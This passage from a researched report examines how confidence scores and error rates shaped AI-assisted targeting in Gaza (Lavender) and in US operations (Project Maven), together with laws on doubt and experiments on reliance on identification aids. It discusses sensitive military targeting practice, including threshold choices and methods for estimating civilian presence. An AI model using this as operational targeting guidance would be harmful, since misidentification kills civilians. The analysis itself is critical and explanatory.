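|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | – |
| 80 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 70% |
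| 70 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 5,000 people, 3,000 of whom are not militants. An officer who knows only that the list was 95% correct at a threshold of 90 cannot tell this from the screen, where the new names look the same as the old ones. Militants were also a small minority of Gaza's population, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong names, just as it does when a system looks for military vehicles on a mostly civilian road.

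A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 4,100 militants to the list, along with 3,900 people who are not militants. The commander cannot use a statistical method to decide whether to accept that. Experts in international law and AI warfare similarly told +972 Magazine that the deaths in Gaza resulted from human decisions, while other commentators wrote of weapons killing at whim.

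The label's meaning also changed. B. said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then started flagging police officers and civil defence personnel. A rating of 80 therefore estimates something different under the broad definition than under the narrow one.

### What the 90% sample covered

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

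A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an average. If the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. On a list of 37,000, an error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed.

The 90% accuracy figure applies to the threshold and definition in force when the staff drew the sample. B. linked the list's size to how strict the army's criteria were, so the error rate at the peak of 37,000 names may well have been above 10%. Phone data could also go out of date. One source said that Palestinians constantly change phones in wartime, lose them or give them to a friend or a wife, so a correct link between a phone and its owner could be wrong a week later.

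It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 says they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the other 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct, fewer than 90% of the sample belonged to the military wing.

The average may be far off for a single name. Suppose that 250 of 300 sampled people had high ratings because several kinds of evidence agreed, and 245 of them were militants. The other 50 had high ratings mainly because of one phone, and 25 of them were militants. The sample is 90% correct, but a man in the smaller group has only a 50% chance of being a militant. An officer can tell which group a man is in by looking at the evidence behind the rating, a step the army had reportedly made optional.

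B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check can detect that a militant's wife has his phone, but not that he has given it to his son, his brother or another man, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

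### The Israeli denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to estimate whether somebody is one, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and require the military to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

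The evidence that Lavender predicts membership is fairly strong. The Unit 8200 lecture described a tool that does this, and three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of being a member. The Post's investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald), draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. How carefully analysts checked each name is harder to establish. The IDF's account of what its directives require and the officers' account of what they did could both be accurate. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

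Dwoskin's sources gave longer checking times than B. did. They said many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and that this took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

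*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of automation bias among US cadets, cites the Post's investigation in calling the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". It argues that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Post's reporting only partly supports this. It shows that 20 seconds was not the rule everywhere, but it also supports +972's account that the check sometimes consisted only of confirming the target's sex. Practice probably varied between units and over time. One of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. The officers' account is also compatible with commanders choosing a confidence level, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate and waives individual checks has chosen one.

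The Post also found that scores could be left out as information moved up the chain of command. An analyst could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but nobody told senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. Commanders who do not know that an algorithm was involved would not know to ask about its threshold or error rate.

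An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must approve any recommendation. The IDF claimed in a statement to the newspaper that these tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

### From a Maven detection to a strike

Project Maven's computer vision consists of object detectors like those described earlier. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) reports that contractors train the models on large amounts of drone video and other imagery. The military then runs them on live feeds from a war zone to pick out objects or possible targets. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds in one display for military staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, it allowed 20 people in a US Army corps to match the performance of a targeting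 cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff, so each of the 20 presumably has far more detections to judge.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press, he later told NPR. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

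The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Maven's detection was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. A vehicle detector would draw the same box, with nearly the same score, around a van carrying farm workers and the same van carrying Islamic State fighters. Raising the score from 0.80 to 0.99 would only make it more certain that the object was a vehicle. No vehicle score could settle the disagreement between Barakat and the US military about the harm he reported. In the middle of a raid, the commander had to use other information to judge who was inside a vehicle that observers had not been following.

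Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional scenario, based on technology in current use, in which a person takes the same step from objects to their meaning. Software watching a disused community centre labels some objects as large boxes or crates, and uses size and gait to label the people loading them as men of military age. An analyst concludes that the crates are probably connected with recent attacks, which could be wrong even if every label is right. Somebody recommends an urgent strike before the trucks leave.

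Casualty totals cannot show whether Maven has made strikes more or less harmful. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports Airwars' figures for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, so deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven's introduction, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

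### What the scores leave out

Neither a Lavender rating nor a Maven detection measures intent. People who move house often may be hiding from an army or fleeing its bombs, and most of Gaza's population was soon fleeing. A truck near a military site may be delivering ammunition or food.

The scores also do not show whether the person or object is still there. A detection is evidence about one video frame, and a vehicle may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. The Israeli military reportedly tracked the phones of people on Lavender's lists with another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a person entered the family home. The officers said the person was sometimes not inside when the bomb hit, because nobody had verified the information in real time.

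Expected civilian harm requires a separate estimate. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing individual cases. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually.

A soldier described to the Post one method of estimating civilian presence, used in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby mobile tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Suppose all 1,000 residents of a district are at home, but 500, many of them children, have no phone, and half of the other 500 have phones without power. Only 250 phones connect, so the formula gives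 25% and the light turns green even though nobody has left. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, which made it harder to charge phones.

### The legal rules on doubt

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires armed forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, notes that this duty of distinction is also customary law. The duty therefore binds Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the protocol.

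Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Neither article gives a number, and states disagree about how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In earlier versions of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law required any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless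 the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision did not set a percentage for how strong that information must be.

A correctly labelled person may still not be a lawful target. The IDF holds that forces may attack members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and anyone who directly participates in hostilities. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a wider category than either. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts as members only those whose continuous role is to take a direct part in fighting, which leaves out many cooks, clerks and recruiters. Membership can also end, and one person told the Post that some soldiers worried that the military was relying on facial recognition without confirming that the people it matched were still active. Even a correctly identified soldier is protected from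 attack when surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

People disagree about whether any percentage can satisfy the rules on doubt. One argument for using a percentage is that human analysts also make mistakes and the law does not demand certainty. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person was a combatant. Kahn and colleagues treat the confidence level that commanders accept as part of Israel's rules of engagement. One of +972's sources argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

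Human Rights Watch considers positive-unlabeled learning inadequate for identifying lawful targets. It objects that the method puts a whole population under suspicion, when the law presumes that people are civilians. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using such software leads to systematic violations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* allows a larger role for probabilities, but calls for other intelligence to corroborate an identification unless the model's certainty is near 100%, "and hopefully even then".

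The critics have the better argument when a percentage describes a whole list. Article 50(1) applies to each person separately, and a list that is 90% correct can include people whose files would raise obvious doubt if someone read them. Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. A high rating does not remove that duty if an officer has access to the file and time to read it. The case for using a rating is much stronger when analysts use it only to choose which files to read first.

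## Soldiers using identification aids that report their reliability

A soldier with a rifle may have three or four seconds to decide whether a figure is a friend or an enemy, compared with the about 20 seconds the Israeli officer B. had for each name. Army researchers in the United States and Canada have tested devices to help with this decision, and in several experiments they told the users how reliable the device was. None of the aids in the main experiments used machine learning. Some imitated an exchange of coded signals, and others displayed answers the researchers had programmed. The experiments are still the closest evidence on how people with weapons act on a doubtful identification from a machine.

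### Aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

The US Army's Individual Combat Identification System has a unit on the rifle and another on the helmet. When the soldier aims at a figure and presses a switch, the rifle unit sends a coded laser signal. If the figure is wearing a working helmet unit, called a transponder, it returns a coded radio reply and the shooter gets the answer "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the answer is "unknown".

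The aid shows "unknown" for an enemy because he has no transponder. It shows the same result for a civilian, an allied soldier with different equipment, or a comrade whose battery is flat. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, cites an estimate that the hardware is nearly 99% reliable, but expects much lower reliability in combat for these reasons.

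Kogler tested a simulated identification aid with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets that stayed up for three or four seconds, 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, ten targets wore an enemy camouflage pattern and five wore the US one. The soldiers fired without an aid, with an aid that recognised all five friendly targets, and with one that recognised three of the five. Kogler called the second aid 60% reliable and told the soldiers the reliability before each run. They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

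Soldiers with the perfect aid hit no friendly targets in 180 presentations. Without an aid, soldiers wearing the darkest goggles shot an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets. The 60% aid significantly reduced the number of friendly targets shot with the darkest goggles but made no significant difference with the lighter ones. The aids did not slow soldiers down or cause them to miss more enemies. Although querying a target took an average of 1.9 seconds, soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one.

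The figure of 60% describes only how the aid handled friends. It gave the right answer for 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%, if "unknown" counts as right for an enemy. Of its 12 "unknown" answers, ten were for enemies, or 83%. A soldier who hears "60% reliable" could take it to mean any of these three things, and the one that matters when the aid answers "unknown" is the 83%. That share also depends on who is in front of the rifle. The first row below is Kogler's test, and the other two are invented mixtures with the same aid:

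| Targets | "Unknown" answers | Enemies among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 enemies, 5 friends | 12 | 83% |
| 5 enemies, 10 friends | 9 | 56% |
| 10 enemies, 5 friends, 15 civilians | 27 | 37% |

Even a perfect aid would do little better in the last case. It would show "unknown" for 25 people, of whom ten (40%) would be enemies. Kogler's range had no civilian targets, so the perfect aid's "unknown" always meant "enemy" there. A soldier who learned on the range to treat "unknown" as "enemy" would endanger civilians in a town.

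Soldiers told Kogler that they relied more on the aid than on their eyes when wearing the darkest goggles, and in those goggles they shot friends whom the 60% aid had marked "unknown". Kogler treats this as misuse of the aid, but the soldiers had some reason for it. They could hardly see the camouflage, their orders were to shoot every enemy on sight, and 10 of the 12 "unknown" targets in each run were enemies. Shooting all 12 would have hit two friends per run, fewer than the 3.4 they hit with no aid. Knowing the aid's reliability could not have helped them pick out those two friends.

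The announcement may also have had little effect on them. On a six-point scale from "100% vision" to "100% combat ID", the soldiers' answers for the 60% aid did not differ significantly from those for the perfect one. With 12 people, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Researchers call it over-reliance, or misuse, when people accept an aid's wrong answers, and under-reliance, or disuse, when they reject its correct ones. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the correct answers and reject the wrong ones.

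In 2001, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues tested whether people rely too much or too little on a detector. They showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. A simulated detector gave its own answer, which was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, though Kogler's summary gives the highest level as 100%. Kogler reports that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance even when the detector was poor, and that the students were not especially sensitive to its accuracy. Dzindolet's team suggested several causes, including too much trust in the detector and too little motivation to search the slide. Kogler studied the question on a firing range partly because students looking at slides risk nothing by being wrong.

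Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helped to tell people how reliable the "unknown" answers from a simulated rifle-mounted aid were. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability on their own, but those who were told it trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately. Bryant (2009) summarises the work, which was part of a Canadian defence research project, in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

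To measure reliance, Wang and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how readily the person shoots when the evidence is unclear. The researchers calculated both from how often a participant shot enemies and how often the participant shot friends, and then compared the measured bias with the best possible one. In simplified form, the best bias after an "unknown" answer is:

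β = (chance of a friend / chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of letting an enemy go)

The participant should shoot only if the target's appearance is at least β times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, and shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally serious mistakes, β is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the participant should shoot even at a figure that looks somewhat more like a friend than an enemy. If only 67% are enemies, β rises to about 0.5. A participant who is told 67% but shoots as readily as if it were 80% is over-relying on the aid.

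If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, the two values become 2.5 and 5, and the participant should hold fire unless the figure clearly looks like an enemy. Experimenters set these penalties with points in a laboratory, whereas the law and the rules of engagement set them in war. The choice between "friend" and "enemy" also omits civilians.

Wang and colleagues could give participants a true reliability figure because they controlled how many friends and enemies appeared. A unit in the field would have to estimate the proportion of each.

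Telling people about a fault does not always help them. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) also tested a system that displays the positions of friendly troops. A ten-second delay in the positions greatly reduced the system's benefit, whether or not users knew about it. That makes sense, because users who know a position is ten seconds old still don't know where the friendly soldier is now.

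Telling people about a machine's bias can also push them further toward its errors. Justin Hollands told the technology site Motherboard that, in later Canadian work on automated target detection, participants who learned of the system's bias were more likely to identify targets "in accordance with" that bias. Detection was much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* concludes that the system helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it. Hollands's statement does not support the claim that this knowledge brought a further improvement, because following the system's bias more closely would help on some targets and hurt on others.

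### Ways of displaying reliability

A soldier in a firefight cannot look up a reliability figure, so the Canadian group also proposed three ways to put it in view. The first was a graphic that dims and breaks up as reliability falls. The other two showed reliability as a proportion, one on a continuous scale and the other in separate segments.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared the dimming graphic with the continuous scale. They also varied whether the aid showed reliability in the same symbol as the target's identity or separately. According to Bryant, participants told friends from enemies better with the dimming graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. One explanation for the second result is that people in a hurry can read a separate "friend" or "unknown" and never look at the reliability.

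On a real battlefield, a symbol that fades becomes hard to see in just those cases where the soldier needs to notice the doubt. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) raise this problem in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* for the box that a headset draws around a target. A separate display beside the box avoids the problem but adds clutter. Many standard statistical graphics also take training to read, and even experts often misread simple error bars.

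Gardony and colleagues drew on two better-supported ideas. The first is to state a chance as a frequency, such as 3 out of 10, and draw it as ten objects with three filled in. Earlier research found that people understand frequencies better than percentages, especially people who are weak at arithmetic. The second is to show uncertainty with an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot, which displays one possible value after another. The more the values vary, the less certain the estimate is.

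Whether confidence is shown as a word or a symbol may matter less. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports a study, with no military content, in which people saw a forecast risk and the forecaster's confidence in it, then decided whether to turn a system off. Compared with high confidence, low confidence made people more likely to turn the system off when the risk was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Text labels and small symbols had much the same effect. So people do act on a stated confidence, but the direction of its effect can depend on the number it accompanies.

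Displaying uncertainty can also change how sure people feel without making them more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialist users were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence had no significant relation to their performance. If operators become more hesitant after a lesson on uncertainty, a trainer therefore cannot assume that their judgment has improved.

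### A bar and ten dots in virtual reality

Gardony and colleagues at the US Army's Soldier Center and a research centre it runs with Tufts University tested a display much closer to a classifier's score. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a single armed figure walk briskly towards them down a street. They had to decide from the figure's camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

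The researchers varied how hard the decision was by changing the figure's distance and camouflage. The figure started 50 or 75 metres away. It wore a pure friendly or enemy pattern, a 65% mixture of the two, or a 51% mixture that made friend and enemy almost impossible to tell apart. Soldiers earned points, and on a very few trials an enemy shot first.

A box surrounded the figure in every trial. In one block of trials, the display added nothing else. In a second, a horizontal bar above the box showed an estimate from 0, meaning "100% friendly", to 100, meaning "100% enemy". In a third, a row of ten dots showed the same estimate rounded to the nearest ten, so that 75 filled eight dots. A programmed random process changed the estimate ten times a second and grew steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

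This scale is easy to misread. A confidence score usually accompanies one label, so 0.50 on "enemy" is a weak result. On Gardony's scale, one number shows both the likely identity and how uncertain it is. Two filled dots mean the figure is probably a friend, and five mean the system cannot distinguish friend from enemy. A hurried soldier might misread five red-hot dots out of ten as a moderate threat.

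The researchers expected both displays to reduce errors, and the dots to do best, but overall they found little evidence of either. Soldiers misjudged 27% of the figures in pure camouflage, 30% of the 65% mixtures and 48% of the 51% mixtures. The last rate is close to guessing. They were wrong more often about figures that started far away (40%) than near (30%).

The displays did seem to change which mistakes the soldiers made. The table gives the estimated error rates for figures in pure camouflage, where careful looking could have settled the matter:

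| Start and display | Wrong when soldiers answered "enemy" | Wrong when soldiers answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With only a box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training, which teaches soldiers to avoid shooting their own side. With both displays, soldiers remained cautious about near figures but not about far ones. With the dots, one in three figures that soldiers called an enemy was a friend, compared with fewer than one in five with the box alone.

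Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the display more when they cannot see well, which fits what Kogler's soldiers reported in dark goggles. If so, the soldiers in Gardony's study trusted the display more when its estimate was near its least accurate. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, and a brisk walker covers perhaps six metres in that time, so a figure that started 75 metres away was still almost 70 metres away when they answered. The paper does not report how often the estimate was right at that point, so readers cannot work out how much reliance would have been appropriate.

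The evidence for the loss of caution is weak. The researchers dropped seven of the 36 soldiers because of discomfort, poor performance, missing data or drowsiness, which left 29. They also removed some blocks in which the remaining soldiers were drowsy. For far figures, the 95% interval for wrong "enemy" answers runs from 6% to 34% with the box and from 20% to 47% with the dots, so the two overlap widely. The paper compares "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display, but it does not report the direct test its conclusion requires, which is whether the difference between those answers varied by display.

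The results table also contains a mistake. For far figures with the bar, it reports 39% with an interval of 1% to 22%, which does not include 39%. The same interval appears in the row for near figures with the box, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row. The 39% itself is consistent with the zero difference the table reports between the two kinds of answer.

The researchers acknowledge that a coding error added a variable delay of about a second to response times for distant figures. They left response times out of the analysis, so the experiment cannot show whether the displays made soldiers faster or slower. The points system also had a large effect. In the group's earlier experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), which had no points, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to respond. A display might help soldiers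 who take that long even if it doesn't help those who answer in three seconds.

Armies are moving towards displays that show how reliable an identification is. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes work to put target recognition on small drones, whose video soldiers now search by eye. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* offers a way to test displays before soldiers depend on them. In the study, a tactical map showed uncertain identities either as a written label or as a dot that gave details when the user pointed at it. A simulated battle paused at decision points so that users' understanding could be assessed.

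### A figure for the system and a score for the case

In all these experiments, people relied more on an aid when they could not see well, and they judged its reliability badly without help. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that telling people an aid's true reliability improves how they rely on it. But a single percentage leaves out a good deal, including the kind of mistake the aid makes.

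Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 civilians to find tanks in pictures of grassland. Icons correctly marked 25% to 100% of the targets. All the errors were tanks without an icon for one group and houses with a tank icon for the other. At the same overall reliability, false icons hurt performance more than missing ones, probably because they drew people's eyes to the wrong place. Errors also mattered more for distant tanks. A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, so two aids that are both "70% reliable" can place very different demands on a soldier.

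Participants' trust ratings changed much less than their performance did. But in a second experiment by the Canadian group, changes in how the aid worked and gave its answers altered people's trust but generally not their reliance. Asking operators whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

The percentage of correct identifications also doesn't measure how accurately an aid locates a threat. Graybeal and co-workers had soldiers search scenes using cues, some of which pointed slightly to one side of the threat. The cues helped a great deal, but less when they were imprecise.

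A system's reliability figure is an average, but a soldier decides about one target at a time. As with the truck detections on open road and under trees, the average can be too low for clear targets and too high for hidden ones. Soldiers can use scores for individual targets to tell these cases apart, but only if the scores are calibrated for both. If a classifier is right 80% of the time but displays 0.95 for every target, the tested 80% is the better guide.

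Ideally, an operator would have both numbers and know which was which. The closest test of this is the West Point aircraft task, in which Kahn and colleagues described the system's testing and training to participants, then gave them advice marked as high or low confidence.

Wang and colleagues gave participants a figure they knew to be true, whereas a raw score of 0.87 may never have been checked. Their result supports telling operators how accurate a system was in tests under similar conditions, but gives much less support to showing them an unchecked score. In Gardony's experiment, which came closest to showing an unchecked score, a changing estimate did not clearly improve accuracy.

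## What people do with a wrong confidence score, and whether warnings help

Gardony's soldiers had a few seconds to use an estimate that changed ten times a second. Researchers have tested civilians on slower tasks, controlling the accuracy of the advice, its displayed confidence, or both. Participants generally followed the displayed confidence whether or not it was accurate. In the main test of warnings, people who learned that the scores were wrong became more cautious, but their decisions did not improve.

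### Accurate scores without better decisions

For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and a model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the workers saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as being correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

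Seeing the confidence scores changed when the workers relied on the model. Without scores, they switched to its answers about equally often whether its confidence was very high or close to chance. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for workers who couldn't see the model's answer and had to decide whether to hand it the case.

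Final accuracy did not improve. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the model struggled with the same cases. The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest.

Suppose a classifier is right on 55% of its low-score cases and 95% of its high-score cases, while an operator working alone is right on 52% and 80%. An operator who accepts the high-scoring labels and replaces the low-scoring ones with their own judgment will do slightly worse than one who accepts every label. The score correctly identifies the doubtful cases, but the operator is no better at them than the classifier. If a radio intercept lets the operator get 70% of the low-score cases right, the same rule raises accuracy on those cases to 70%, compared with 55% from accepting every label.

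Zhang's group tried to give some workers this kind of advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling the workers so. This made no significant difference, but marital status was of little use, since the model's accuracy on a random sample fell only from 84% to 83% without it.

In a smaller experiment with nine people, the researchers replaced the score with a chart of how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The chart did not help people tell reliable predictions from doubtful ones. Explaining the uncertainty may work better than explaining the prediction. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer and traced most of its uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. In a study with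 medical experts, such explanations made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones than uncertainty scores alone did. The explanations can also prompt users to look for information the model lacks, which Zhang's workers could not do.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested inaccurate confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The paper later appeared under a different title, and the figures here come from the 2024 version. In the first experiment, 126 people recruited online looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. People working without help got 65% right.

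The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 70% of the time for everyone and varied only the confidence it displayed. That confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the rest, and each score stayed within 15 points of its group's average. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, without ever learning which answers were right.

After the practice, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one chose correctly, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most thought its confidence was about right. They had little evidence besides how often the AI agreed with them.

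The scores still affected their decisions. The rate of misuse, or switching to wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the calibrated group and by 7 in each of the other two. The gain was smaller with the underconfident AI because its low scores led people to reject correct advice.

Li and colleagues call a model calibrated if its average confidence equals its average accuracy. That is a looser standard than calibration at every score, because it doesn't require answers scored 80% to be right more often than answers scored 60%.

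### What the warning changed

In a second experiment, the researchers recruited another 126 people and told them about the AI's calibration before the practice photographs. People with the overconfident AI read that such a system might report 90% confidence but be correct only 70% of the time. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 test photographs.

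This time 74% recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 76% that it was underconfident. With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but people also followed less of the correct advice. Accuracy rose by 8 points after the advice, which is not significantly different from the 7-point rise without a warning.

The paper's numbers add up only if its rate of disuse includes photographs on which the person had already given the AI's correct answer and had no reason to switch. The rate is 73% even for the calibrated AI in the first experiment, but this does not mean that people rejected most of its correct advice. The table converts the published averages into photographs per person, assuming that people changed an answer only to adopt the AI's. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

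| AI and instructions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no information | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Overconfident, no information | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Underconfident, no information | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Calibrated, with information and feedback | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Overconfident, with warning and feedback | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Underconfident, with warning and feedback | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

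The warning about overconfidence halved the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice. But people who were warned also made about 1.5 fewer corrections each, which cancelled most of the benefit. People who knew that the AI was underconfident should have accepted more of its advice, but they accepted only slightly more.

Participants seem to have thought that faulty confidence scores meant the AI's predictions were faulty too. Among people with the overconfident AI, average trust in its predictions was 5.2 on a seven-point scale without the warning and 4.4 with it, although the predictions were equally accurate in both cases. Trust also fell among people with the underconfident AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill.

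The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example showed a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but the real gap was 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a score of 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% that people achieved alone, so it would make sense to reject the advice. Subtracting the correct 10 points gives 70%, which makes the advice worth taking. This cannot explain how the underconfident group behaved, because their warning also had a 20-point example and should have made them accept more advice.

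The experiment tested the written statement, the practice feedback and the accuracy summary together, so it cannot show the effect of each one. The people who got the warning and those who didn't were in separate experiments, which makes the comparison weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Nobody tried a warning that gave the size of the error, such as "subtract 10 points from every score".

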